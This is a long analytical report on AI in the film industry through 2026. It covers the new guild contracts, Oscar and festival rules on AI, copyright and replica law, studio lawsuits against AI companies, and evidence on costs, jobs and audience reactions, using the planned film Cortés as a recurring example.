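Steven Spielberg said in 2026 that he had never used AI in his films and strongly opposed letting it replace human creativity. On its own, this describes how he wants to work, and other directors may prefer to work differently. Astin's argument about training gives them a reason to refuse AI too, because every film that uses a model trained on unlicensed performances has the same problem. Banderas agreed to appear in *Cortés*, but MiniMax has not disclosed the sources used to train Utopai's video model, so his agreement does not show whether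 other performers' work was used to generate the scenery.

Lyonne would respond by licensing the data. If Moonvalley's method works well enough for a feature, Astin's argument becomes a reason to choose a different model rather than refuse AI. Spielberg's and Whoopi Goldberg's concerns would remain, though Goldberg's may not last. She said that audiences can still tell AI performers from human ones because "we move differently", but each new video model makes that less certain.

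Mercedes Kilmer makes the best case for using replicas with consent. She argues, in effect, that replicas are coming anyway, so performers and their families are better off setting terms and prices now than leaving this to companies or lawmakers. Caine and McConaughey acted on much the same reasoning. Consent protects the person whom the software copies, but not the actor who might have taken over the part of Father Fintan or the narrator who might have read *The Odyssey*. It is also most useful to people who can afford to refuse, as Shaan Sharma of SAG-AFTRA's board pointed out when he voted against the 2023 contract.

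Schrader supports wide use of AI, but his remark that the jobs are gone is a prediction, not a reason to welcome the loss. Nicholas Kazan's long struggle to get *Cortés* made supports a better argument, since a film that is too expensive to make employs no one. If AI makes *Cortés* affordable, Banderas gets a part, a crew gets work and audiences get a film that would not otherwise exist.

That argument is strong for a film about the conquest of Mexico, with its armies and vanished city, but weaker for a director like Schrader, who made *First Reformed* with Ethan Hawke and Amanda Seyfried for about $3.5 million.

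## What unions, awards bodies and the law required by late 2026

Hollywood's writers, actors and directors ratified new four-year contracts between April and June 2026, this time without a strike. That spring the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, tightened its rules on AI, and in August a European labelling requirement took effect. Some of these rules will apply to *Cortés* wherever its producers film, while others depend on whether the producers signed a union contract. They have not disclosed whether they did.

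### The writers' and directors' contracts

The writers settled first. On 24 April, WGA (2026) announced that members had approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456, or 90.38% in favour. About 9,000 had voted in 2023, after the strike, according to Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers’ guild vote in favour of new contract*. The studios had pushed for a five-year contract instead of the usual three, and the two sides agreed on four, so the terms last until 1 May 2030.

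The contract keeps every AI protection from 2023 and adds one on training. According to the WGA's summary, a company that licenses members' scripts, or the films and series made from them, to train a commercial AI system must notify the guild in writing. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but it has no veto and no fixed share of the money. In 2023 it had asked for a ban on such training. Its main concern in 2026 was its health fund, which will get at least $321 million in extra contributions over the four years.

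The directors' union, the Directors Guild of America (DGA), finished last, announcing the ratification of its contract on 26 June. The contract renews a 2023 promise that a person must do the members' work, and it establishes the director's control over AI-generated footage, according to DGA (2026). That control matters because the images in an AI-assisted film can keep changing long after the shoot. A producer who wanted more canoes in a battle could generate them without asking the director. If the contract covers *Cortés*, Alex Proyas has a claim to decide on such shots.

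### The actors' contract

SAG-AFTRA's new contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. Its AI terms mostly close gaps in the 2023 agreement, as the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) explains:

| Situation | Under the 2023 contract | Under the 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Producer builds a replica from the film's own footage, without a scan | No explicit protection | The same protections as for a scanned replica |
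| Producer uses a replica that someone else made, such as one the actor owns | Consent and a freely negotiated fee | Consent, at least the daily minimum, and residuals where a live performance would earn them |
| Producer uses a replica to dub the actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed if filming begins on or after 1 July 2027 |
| Producer alters a performance but keeps to what was "scripted" | The term could be stretched to a later script | Only a script the actor had received by the last day of performing the scene counts |

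The rule on scripts addresses a complaint from 2023. Suppose an actor plays a general who spares a prisoner, and the producer later rewrites the scene so that the general orders an execution. Under the old wording, the producer could have argued that using AI to change the actor's lines kept to the script. Now the rewritten scene doesn't count as the script, so the producer has to ask for the actor's consent.

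Other clauses govern a replica after it is made. During a strike, a producer may not use a replica if the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work. The producer must limit who has access to it. A producer that transfers a replica to another company remains responsible for the actor's protections unless the union approves the new owner's finances and the new owner accepts the same duties in writing. The transfer clause may be one of the more useful ones, because young AI companies can fail or be sold.

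The contract does less to protect actors from pressure to agree to a scan. Producers now need an "articulable business reason" for requesting one, but they don't have to volunteer it. An actor who refuses can presumably still lose the job, which SAG-AFTRA acknowledged could happen under the old terms.

#### Synthetic performers and the "Tilly Tax"

Before the negotiations, people in the industry expected the union to demand a payment, nicknamed the "Tilly Tax" after Tilly Norwood, whenever a producer used a synthetic performer. The producer would have paid into a fund what a union member would have earned for the part, which would have removed much of the saving. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the idea was a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

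Instead, the union got producers to accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and to state that they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. Producers have to show this value in comparison with both a live actor and a digital replica. For instance, if a stunt is too dangerous for a person, the union can ask why producers can't use a replica of a union member, who would be paid and could refuse.

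Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects notice, bargaining and any arbitration to take about a month. If the producer breaks the rules, the union can seek damages greater than the fee a human would have earned. The two sides did not define "significant additional value", so an arbitrator may have to. Crabtree-Ireland argues that this uncertainty deters companies because one that guesses wrong will be penalized. That is plausible for a leading role, where a month's delay can upset a whole schedule, but less convincing for small parts, which a producer could plan well ahead and which few people would notice.

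The definition of a synthetic performer also leaves a way to avoid the procedure. The character must come from generative AI, fill a role for which no human was hired, and create the clear impression of a real human performer. It must not be recognisable as a particular person, and no human may voice it. A producer could therefore avoid these rules by hiring an actor to voice a generated character.

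#### Training, the vote and the objections

The actors' clause on training resembles the writers'. A producer who sells an outside company a licence to train AI on union performances must tell the union and, if asked, meet to discuss the licence. The clause covers only "public-facing, commercially-available" systems, so it probably would not cover a custom model that a studio keeps for its own use, like those Adobe is developing for Disney.

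Members approved the contract with 91.42% of the vote on a turnout of 19.25%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. Approval was higher than in 2023, but turnout had halved. About 18% of eligible members voted yes, compared with about 30% in 2023. The share voting no fell proportionally more, from about 8% to under 2%.

Some members objected to committing the union to a four-year contract while AI was changing so quickly, Media City Groove reported, citing the newsletter The Dailies. Their objection has some support, since the uproar over Norwood came less than two years after members ratified the previous contract. The bargaining procedure lets the union respond to individual cases before 2030, but the union can't rewrite the definition until then without the studios' agreement.

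### Oscars and festivals

In April 2025, the Academy adopted the principle that AI tools neither help nor harm a film's chances of a nomination, in its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars* (2025). It told voters to consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative work. The principle remains in the current rules, as Africanews' *The Oscars are drawing a new line on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported, but since May 2026 the rules have also set firm limits in two areas.

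An Oscar nomination for acting now requires a role "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" and credited in the film's legal billing. Screenplays must be "human-authored". The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) also lets the Academy ask for more information about how the makers used AI and what humans created. The Academy's announcement includes no similar ban for visual effects, production design or editing, so an AI-generated city could in principle help a film win an Oscar.

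The acting rule excludes Norwood. NPR's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026) noted that Norwood's Instagram account had featured the line "Can't wait to go to the Oscars!" two months earlier. The rule probably also excludes the AI-generated Val Kilmer in *As Deep as the Grave*, since Kilmer filmed none of the part. Cases in between are harder to judge because the Academy has not set a percentage of a role that an actor must perform in person.

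These rules cover films released in 2026. *Cortés* will come out in 2027 at the earliest, so it will compete under a later version. If the writing rule stays the same, the film should have little trouble meeting it, because Nicholas Kazan was working on the story decades before software could write a screenplay.

The big European festivals are more permissive. La Biennale di Venezia's *Regulations* for the 2026 Venice festival include "works created with the contribution of Artificial Intelligence" among the kinds of cinema it aims to promote, and set no separate limit on AI for the acting or screenplay prizes. A film must still have its world premiere at Venice and, for the main competition, be chosen by the selectors.

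The Festival de Cannes' *2026 Regulations* (2025) contain no clause on AI, and the Associated Press reported in Newsday (2026) that the festival was issuing no decree against it "for now". The 2026 selection included Steven Soderbergh's documentary about John Lennon's last interview, which used Meta's AI tools to create surreal images. Most critics in Cannes disliked the images. Thierry Frémaux, the festival's artistic director, said it stood with everyone whose job AI could harm and that legislation on AI was needed.

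The Berlin film festival's entry form now asks filmmakers whether they used AI at any stage. The festival's director, Tricia Tuttle, said the question was meant to gather information and that the selection rules would not change for now, according to Caligari's *Berlinale investigates the use of AI in submitted films*. Utopai reportedly hopes to premiere *Half Moon* there in February, and the film's makers would have to answer yes.

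### What copyright protects in a mixed film

Someone who buys the rights to a film is mostly paying for the power to stop others from copying it. In the United States, that power depends on human authorship. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that AI output can be protected only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements" (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). This can happen when a person's own work remains visible in the output or when a person creatively arranges or modifies it, but writing a prompt is not enough by itself.

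A work does not lose copyright protection because AI was used as an aid. For example, a shot keeps its copyright if an editor uses AI to remove a microphone from it. ETCentric's *Copyright Office Says AI ‘Assisted’ Content Can Be Protected* (2025) concluded that the office's decision cleared the way for more AI in post-production.

In a film that mixes human-made and AI-generated images, copyright protection is uneven. An epic might have 1,200 shots, 300 of them generated entirely from written prompts. Copyright would protect the screenplay, the filmed performances and the music, because they have human authors. It would also protect the choice and order of all 1,200 shots, so a website that copied the whole film would infringe. But a rival who copied only a ten-second view of a city from one of the 300 generated shots might not infringe. If a designer had first painted the city, and the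 painting's details were still visible in the shot, the owner could claim copyright in those details.

The Copyright Office took the same approach in 2023 with *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with images from the AI generator Midjourney. It protected the author's text and her arrangement of the pictures, but not the individual pictures. Anyone registering a film must identify any AI-generated parts that are more than minor and exclude them from the claim.

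Courts have settled the copyright question only for works that no person claims to have authored. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture and named his software as its author. He lost, and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal. Because Thaler had not claimed to be the author himself, the case left open how much a person must contribute to a work for it to be copyrighted, according to Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter*.

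A case in Colorado may help to settle whether prompting an AI can count as authorship. Jason Allen won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022 with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image he made with Midjourney using, he said, at least 624 prompts. The Copyright Office asked him to exclude the generated parts from his claim and rejected the application when he refused, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*. Allen sued. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) described the case as still pending in late May. A win for Allen would strengthen studios' claims to shots that a director refined over many attempts, while a loss would give studios more reason to start from drawings, paintings or filmed footage.

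### The studios' lawsuits

Several studios are experimenting with AI while suing the companies that make it. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 in a federal court in California, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed that September. The studios claim that Midjourney copied their films and characters to train its models, and that its output reproduces characters such as Darth Vader. A court could accept one claim and reject the other, since a model might be trained lawfully and still produce an unlawful copy.

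Midjourney relies on fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. It also wants evidence of how the studios use AI, which could make their objections look inconsistent. A magistrate judge ordered the three studios to hand over some of this evidence but refused the broader requests as irrelevant or legally privileged, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. The ruling concerns only evidence and gives little indication of who will win.

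The best guide so far to the law on AI training is a case about books. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco held that Anthropic's training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. If other courts reason the same way, how a company acquired its films could matter as much as how it uses them.

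In another case, closer to *Cortés*, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax, whose H3 model is the basis of Utopai X, in September 2025. The studios accused MiniMax of building its video service, Hailuo, on pirated material and advertising it with their characters. H3 came out more than ten months after the suit, and Utopai is not a defendant. But Utopai cannot vouch for H3's undisclosed training data, so Utopai X could also be built on pirated material.

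Distributors usually require a producer to guarantee that a film infringes nobody's rights, and insurers cover the risk that the guarantee is wrong. A judgment against MiniMax would not make every film that used its technology unlawful. But a distributor of *Cortés* could still be sued if a generated helmet or temple copied one from an earlier film, and it might ask Utopai to carry that risk.

### Laws on replicas and labels

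#### The United States

The United States has no general federal law on digital replicas of performers. The NO FAKES Act, which members of Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would give people a national right to control copies of their voice and likeness. The Take It Down Act, in force since May 2025, deals with sexual images published without consent and has little bearing on ordinary films.

States have gone further. A California law in force since January 2025 voids contract terms that let a digital replica replace work an actor would have done in person, if the contract lacks a reasonably specific description of the use and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the actor. The law helps an unrepresented actor who signed a standard form, but does little for a star with an agent and a lawyer.

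A second California law requires the estate's permission to use a replica of a performer in a film within 70 years of the performer's death. Violators owe at least $10,000. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, passed in 2024, extended the state's protection of a person's name and likeness to their voice.

Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose synthetic performers in their ads. The fine is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. Ads for films are exempt if they use the synthetic performer the way the film does, so a trailer for *Misaligned* would not need a label merely because Norwood appears in it.

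#### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required anyone who uses AI professionally to make a "deep fake" to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deep fake as AI-made or AI-altered material that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The rule also applies to companies outside the EU if people use the output there, so an American producer must disclose deep fakes in a film shown in French cinemas.

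The Act has lighter rules for films. The producer of an evidently artistic or fictional work only has to disclose that such material exists, in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment, so Tenochtitlan doesn't need a label every time it appears. The disclosure must come no later than the viewer's first exposure to the material, so a line in the closing credits may be too late, and a short notice at the beginning would be safer. A breach can cost up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

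#### France and Spain

Under France's intellectual property code, a producer needs an actor's written permission to record a performance and show it to the public, which an ordinary film contract provides. The producer also needs permission to use the sound and picture separately. The actor keeps a right to respect for the performance, which no contract can take away. An actor whose calm expression was changed to a sneer in post-production could invoke that right even after signing a broad consent.

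Since 2024, French criminal law has made it an offence to publish AI-generated images or speech of a person without their consent, unless the content is obviously artificial or labelled as such. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a €15,000 fine, or two years and €45,000 if the content is published online.

In Spain, a 1982 law requires a person's express consent to use their image. The person can withdraw consent later but has to compensate the other side for any damage this causes. In January 2026 the government approved a draft reform to cover AI imitations of a face or voice more clearly.

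Another Spanish rule could matter more for Banderas. During an actor's lifetime, a producer needs the actor's express permission to dub a performance into the actor's own language. K5 offered *Cortés* in English, and Spanish speakers are an obvious market for it. SAG-AFTRA's new consent rule for AI dubbing would not help Banderas, because filming reportedly began in autumn 2026, before the rule takes effect. If the Spanish rule applies to his contract, the producers would still need his permission to dub him into Spanish, whether they used another actor or a replica of his voice.

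### *Cortés* in three versions

Under SAG-AFTRA's Global Rule One, members may work only for producers who have signed one of the union's contracts, anywhere in the world. Banderas has worked in American films since the early 1990s and is probably a member, so a union contract may cover his work in Paris even if French law governs most of the crew. Confirming this would require knowing which agreement the production signed for him and which law his own contract names.

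#### Banderas filmed in generated surroundings

If Banderas performs on a stage and the filmmakers place the city behind him, few of the new rules affect him. His ordinary contract covers the recording, and nobody has made a replica of him. He would meet the Academy's current test for an acting nomination because he performs the role himself.

The EU's labelling requirement is less certain to apply. The shots of Tenochtitlan may not count as deep fakes, because the city no longer exists and few viewers will think that somebody filmed it in 1519. A short notice would be easy to add and would remove the doubt. Copyright would protect the performance and the camera work, but it might not protect a view of the city on its own unless that view started from a designer's drawings.

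It is important to establish whether the filmmakers lay his recorded image over the background or run the whole clip through a video model, which would also redraw his face. An actor who had agreed only to the first method might find subtle changes in every shot, and the production would have unintentionally moved into the next version.

#### Banderas's face or body altered by AI

The producers have a reason to alter Banderas's appearance, because Cortés was about 30 years younger in the story than Banderas is now. Making him look younger while keeping his movements and voice would change a recorded performance, so the producers would need his consent under the union contract unless an exception applied. Putting him in a battle he never filmed would require a replica, and the producers would have to give a reasonably specific description of its use. After the 2026 changes, they could not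 avoid that requirement by building the replica from footage instead of a scan.

Whether Banderas automatically received extra pay for a replica would depend on whether he was on Schedule F, the union's terms for stars. In France, he would also keep his right to object to distortions of his performance.

The case for an EU label is strongest for altered footage of Banderas, because he is an existing person and the alteration is meant to look real. The disclosure could still be brief and general. An altered shot that clearly preserves his filmed performance is safer under copyright law than one generated from a prompt.

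Eligibility for an acting Oscar would be harder to judge. If Banderas's wrinkles are altered, the performance is still human, as it is with make-up, but a fully generated duel is not a human performance. The Academy could ask the producers for a record of which shots were filmed with a camera. Utopai should be able to supply much of that information from PAI's records.

#### Crowds of synthetic performers

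The producers don't need Banderas's consent to generate an army. The union's requirements depend on how they make the soldiers and what the soldiers do. If they scan 40 extras and multiply them, the figures are replicas, so each extra must consent and the copies can't count towards the required number of human extras. If software invents the soldiers, no individual has to consent, but the union can demand notice and bargaining when a figure replaces a human in a role and gives the clear impression of being human.

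A warrior who steps forward and threatens Cortés in close-up, with a generated voice, fits the definition well, but five thousand tiny figures on a causeway fit it badly because filmmakers have filled such shots with computer-made soldiers for decades. The producers could argue that the distant crowd adds "significant additional value" because they could never hire that many people, though that argument would not work for the warrior.

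European law covers these figures in less detail. Invented soldiers may need no label if they do not resemble any existing person. Scanned extras are real people and would have rights over their image in both France and Spain. But French law does not give extras the same performers' rights as actors, so the wording of their consent forms is especially important.

The crowd would also have the weakest copyright protection, since a shot with no filmed people and no human design behind it might belong to no one. The Academy would not consider the soldiers for an acting award, but their makers could compete for the visual effects award. An outsider would need to know the number of human extras, the source of the generated faces and which figures had close-ups or lines to apply any of these rules.

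## What the first releases and studies showed about cost, jobs and audiences

Supporters of AI in film argue mainly that it cuts costs, while opponents argue that it takes people's work and that audiences don't want the result. By December 2026 there was evidence on all three points, but much of it came from companies and unions with an interest in the answer, and none of it came from a finished film like *Cortés*.

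### How much AI has saved

The best-known figure is for the building collapse in *The Eternaut* (*El Eternauta*). Ted Sarandos of Netflix told investors in July 2025 that a team using AI tools had finished the sequence 10 times faster than it could have with conventional effects tools, according to the *Earnings call transcript*. He said the conventional cost "wouldn't have been feasible" for a show with that budget.

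Netflix supplied both comparisons, and both cover the same single sequence. Nobody made the collapse with both methods, so the time it would have taken conventionally is an estimate. Netflix gave no figures in days or dollars, and finishing a job 10 times faster doesn't make it 10 times cheaper, because the software and computing also cost money. Finishing the sequence faster doesn't bring the release forward either, unless the rest of the series was waiting for it.

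The remark about feasibility matters because AI tools save money only on effects a producer would have paid for anyway. Suppose an effects company would charge $500,000 for a collapsing building and a team with AI tools can do it for $100,000. A producer who had planned to pay for the collapse saves 80%, but one who would otherwise have cut the scene spends an extra $100,000 to keep it.

A year later Netflix had figures for a longer stretch of footage, the 17 AI-enhanced minutes in *The American Experiment*, a five-episode documentary series with Martin Sheen as the voice of George Washington. If the episodes last about an hour each, those minutes make up about 6% of the series. Sarandos said the makers produced the footage twice as fast and at half the cost of "previous options", according to AllMind's *Q2 2026 Netflix Inc Earnings Call*. The drop from 10 times faster to twice as fast suggests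 that the 2025 sequence was an unusually favourable case, though the two jobs were different.

Netflix's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) mentions lower costs but gives no amounts. It names India's *Glory*, Brazil's *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* and the documentary as productions that used AI for complex sequences. Its examples are bigger crowds, historical battles and shots that establish a fictional world, all of which a film about the conquest of Mexico needs. The company writes that some productions would have had to leave out important shots without AI.

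Netflix doesn't expect to spend less overall. Sarandos said the savings "will likely be reinvested into more content" (Gerut, 2026, *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary*). Its content spending rose from $16.2 billion in 2024 to $17.1 billion in 2025 and could reach $20 billion in 2026.

Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026), a study of creative work in California based on employment data and more than 20 interviews, gives a less flattering account. The owner of a visual-effects company described a high-profile television production that had 15 artists fixing AI output, and said their pay cancelled any saving. At $500 a day each, they cost $7,500 a day. The owner didn't name the show or give a budget, and effects companies have their own reasons to doubt AI. Still, the example includes the cost of correction, which Netflix doesn't itemise in its public figures.

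The clearest cost figure for a whole film is for *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, which opened in October 2026 as China's first fully AI-generated cinema release. *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that it cost $1.5 million. That is very little for a science-fiction feature, but nobody has published what the same film would have cost to make conventionally. Forbes estimated the cost of *Cortés* at less than $10 million, but that film is unfinished.

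### Why cheaper effects may not make a cheap film

A large saving on effects can be a small saving on a film. Take an invented epic with a budget of $40 million, of which $8 million goes on visual effects:

| Item | Conventional production | AI halves the cost of effects | AI also halves the cost of the shoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script, cast and producers | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
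| Crew, sets, costumes and locations | $18 million | $18 million | $9 million |
| Visual effects | $8 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Editing, sound, music and insurance | $4 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Total | $40 million | $36 million | $27 million |
| Saving | | 10% | 32.5% |

If effects take up 20% of a film's budget and AI halves their cost, the whole film costs 10% less (0.2 × 0.5). If AI suits only half of the effects shots, the saving falls to 5%. Even if the effects were free, the film would cost only 20% less.

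The last column assumes generous savings, since every set the crew doesn't build becomes another effects shot, yet the budget is still $27 million. To make this film for $10 million, the producer would also have to spend much less on the cast and post-production staff. Much of a film's budget is pay, so a very large saving usually means hiring fewer people or hiring them for fewer days. Utopai's plan for a crew of 30 to 40 therefore matters more to its cost claims than the price of generating video.

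### Forecasts of job losses

The most prominent forecast was *Future Unscripted* (January 2024), which the Animation Guild, a union of animation workers, commissioned with the Concept Art Association. The consultancy CVL Economics surveyed 300 entertainment business leaders in late 2023, and about two-thirds expected AI to help consolidate or replace existing job titles, according to NAB Amplify.

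The consultancy predicted that by 2026 AI would affect enough tasks in 21.4% of American film, television and animation jobs for employers to merge, replace or eliminate those jobs. Animation Magazine's *Animation Guild Co-Commissioned Study on AI Jobs Impact Demands Urgent Attention* (2024) reports that this came to about 118,500 jobs, including 39,500 in California. Executives' expectations matter because they decide whom to hire, but they were guessing about tools that barely existed. The total also includes jobs that would be merged rather than eliminated.

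### What happened to employment

Employment in film fell sharply. *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (Politano, 2026) traced the decline across the United States, and Otis College measured it in California. *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026) reported on an analysis of Los Angeles County.

| What fell | Period | Decline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US film, television and sound jobs | Four years to summer 2026 | More than 100,000, nearly a third | Politano |
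| California film, television and sound jobs | Late 2022 to 2025 | 29.6% | Otis College |
| Los Angeles County entertainment jobs | Since 2022 | 36% | Hall |
| Los Angeles County production of cinema films | 2019 to 2025 | 52% | Hall |

American film and sound recording companies lost another 3,600 jobs in June 2026 (Manfredi, 2026, *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June*), though one month's figure can depend on which productions are filming.

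The national loss is larger than the 21.4% that CVL Economics predicted, but this doesn't prove the forecast right, because the consultancy was predicting the effect of AI and the employment figures include jobs lost for any reason.

#### The case against blaming AI

Otis College concluded that AI was not responsible for California's job losses. Its researchers ranked occupations by exposure to AI, using three indices, and found that the most exposed quarter had grown faster than the rest. Writers and artists gained jobs after ChatGPT's release, while actors and dancers, who are less exposed to AI by these measures, lost them. That pattern fits a shortage of productions, since actors lose work when studios make fewer series, whether or not the studios use AI.

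California's creative economy, which includes fashion and advertising as well as film, lost 114,000 jobs. The researchers attributed about half of the loss to national trends in these industries and the other half, 57,000 jobs, to conditions in California. If companies there were replacing workers with AI faster than companies elsewhere, the industries most exposed to AI should have done worst compared with the rest of the country, but they did not.

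According to the study, the cause in film and television was the end of "Peak TV", the years when streaming services competed to make as many series as they could. Subscriptions didn't cover the cost, so the services cut budgets and ordered less. California suffered more than most places because it makes so many expensive productions and its prices are about 11% above the national average.

This is good evidence against the claim that ChatGPT's arrival eliminated creative jobs, but weaker evidence that AI played no part. The comparison with other states can't detect AI's effect if it reduced employment across the whole country at once, because those losses would be counted as national industry trends. The three indices date from 2021 to 2024, before most producers could use AI video in finished shots, and the employment data stop in 2025.

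The study covers nine sectors and puts the largest California-specific losses at about 4,500 jobs in a sector. If all nine lost that many, the total would be 40,500, not 57,000, so the even split between California and the industry is uncertain.

#### The case for suspecting it

Every digital branch of the arts was losing jobs while in-person entertainment was still growing, which Politano sees as a sign of AI's influence. But he says it is hard to separate AI's effect from the effects of Hollywood mergers, production moving abroad and competition from social media. Social media alone could produce the same pattern, since a person who watches YouTube instead of a drama series may still go to concerts.

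A report commissioned by several Hollywood unions found that the share of major studios' films shot at least partly in the United States fell from 66% to 54%, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Hollywood Unions Warn U.S. Film & TV Production Is On The Brink*. These films' share of the studios' cast and crew fell further, from 72% to 43%. The unions want help to keep production at home, so they have a reason to stress its move abroad as a cause of job losses. Jobs moved abroad are hard to tell apart from jobs lost to software, because both disappear from American payrolls and a studio may move a shoot and adopt AI in the same year to save money.

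The economist Christos Makridis tried to isolate the effect of AI by comparing how artistic occupations more and less exposed to it changed after late 2022. For example, if pay rose 5% in the more exposed occupations and 6% in the less exposed ones, the estimated effect of AI would be a one-percentage-point reduction in pay growth. This method accounts for shocks that hit all artists equally, but not for a cut in streaming budgets that hit the more exposed occupations harder.

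In the Association for Cultural Economics International's *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, Makridis reports no collapse in earnings. The employment results were ambiguous, and working hours changed more clearly than pay. According to Gallup, some highly exposed occupations had weaker job growth in 2023, but the differences were modest. The study covers artists of all kinds, so a loss confined to film might not show up in the average.

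The losses may also fall mainly on particular groups. In *AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries*, Palmedo, Lutes and Safner (2026) combined census data with job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. They found that employment in film and sound, publishing and broadcasting fell relative to other industries after late 2022. More advertising for AI skills was associated with higher employment among graduates, men and mid-career workers, though the association later weakened. For women, people without a degree, and the youngest and oldest workers, it was negative or not statistically significant. They warn that these findings do not show that AI caused the changes.

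### Effects, voice and freelance work

The interviews in the Otis study help explain why junior workers could suffer first. Effects artists and editors said AI was most reliable at tasks with an obvious right answer, such as removing a stunt performer's wire, sorting footage or tracing an object frame by frame to cut it out of a shot. Beginners often learn the trade by doing these tasks.

None of the people Otis College interviewed described AI replacing an entire role. But one video editor said, "We don't have a budget for an assistant editor anymore," and had heard about AI tools to use instead. For an assistant who is no longer employed, it matters little whether AI took over the whole role or only some of its tasks. Another editor hid their AI use for fear of seeming "expendable", which suggests that surveys may miss some AI use.

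Voice actors report more direct losses. In a survey by the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), 21% said they had lost work to AI, up from 14% a year earlier, according to Enterprise DNA's *Voice Actors Head to DC as AI Job Losses Hit 21 Percent* (2026). The result is plausible because synthetic speech was usable before synthetic film acting, and narration is easier to replace than a performance on camera. But NAVA recruited its 1,379 respondents largely through social media and voice-acting groups, according to its report *The State of Voiceover* (2026). People who had lost work may have been more likely to answer, and the 21% could include people who lost a single advertisement as well as people who lost their careers.

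By contrast, *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) found that video and animation's share of postings on the freelance site Upwork rose 1.38 percentage points in a year, to 9.98% in the first half of 2026. The share for art and illustration fell 0.14 points to 1.10%. Clients offered fixed budgets about 52% higher for AI-related work than for comparable work without AI.

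The authors work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if AI and freelancers complement each other. Shares of postings can also mislead. If a site's total postings fell from 1,000 to 800 in a year and its video postings fell from 86 to 80, video's share would rise from 8.6% to 10%. Someone who makes a company's promotional video with AI may not be able to do the work of a laid-off effects artist, or want to live on what it pays.

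### What a label does to an audience

The studios' worry about audiences is partly about being honest with them. Many people can't tell whether a person or a machine made a work, so AI's effect on audiences may depend on whether anyone tells them it was used. Researchers can test this by showing everyone the same work and changing only whether the label credits a person or AI.

In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people one of two fictional stories of about 200 words. They told some readers that a human wrote it, told others that AI did, and named no author for the rest. The label had no reliable effect on how much people enjoyed the story or whether they would recommend it, but they thought the supposedly human story had taken far longer to write. Readers who assumed more effort also tended to enjoy the story more.

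With about 85 people for each label, the experiment would probably not detect a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, so it could have missed a modest dislike of AI. Reading a very short story also takes little commitment. Someone who spends an evening at the cinema and pays for a ticket may care more about how much effort went into the film.

Other experiments did find a penalty. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which people rated art and poetry lower when they learned that a machine had made it, even though they could hardly tell the difference. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that the pictures people liked tended to be those they believed a person had made, whether or not a person had. This may be because believing in a human artist makes a picture more appealing, or because people assume that anything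 they like was made by a person. The study didn't measure whether anyone would pay for the pictures.

A related experiment with Airbnb profiles may be more relevant to a film that mixes real and generated images. Researchers showed people profiles written by humans but said that AI had written some of them. The false description reduced trust only when people thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Viewers of *Cortés* will know they are seeing a mixture, so they might start to doubt Banderas's performance as well as the city behind him, though nobody has tested this with a film.

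Asking viewers how AI affected them gives a less certain answer. In *PaperTok* (2026), a study of short AI-made videos about science, 36 of 100 audience members said that knowing about the AI had reduced their trust, and 55 said it had made no difference. The study had no comparison group that watched without knowing, so the figures show what people thought had affected them. Trust also matters more in a science video than in an adventure film.

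### Sales and viewing figures

*Sanxingdui: Future Past* is the clearest commercial failure so far. It tells the story of an archaeologist who must save a future world enslaved by AI. *China's First AI Feature Earns Just $253,000 In 11 Days* (Lang, 2026) reports that the film took about $180,000 from more than 10,000 screenings on its opening weekend. That is less than $18 a screening, or about three people at $6 a ticket. After 11 days it had earned $253,000, and the most optimistic forecast for its total was $460,000, less than a third of its budget. Cinemas also keep a large part of ticket sales.

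The producer, Bona Film Group, defended the film as an experiment and was already making another AI science-fiction feature. A company can more easily afford to try again after losing most of $1.5 million than after losing most of $40 million, so low costs may keep AI films coming even if audiences reject the first ones.

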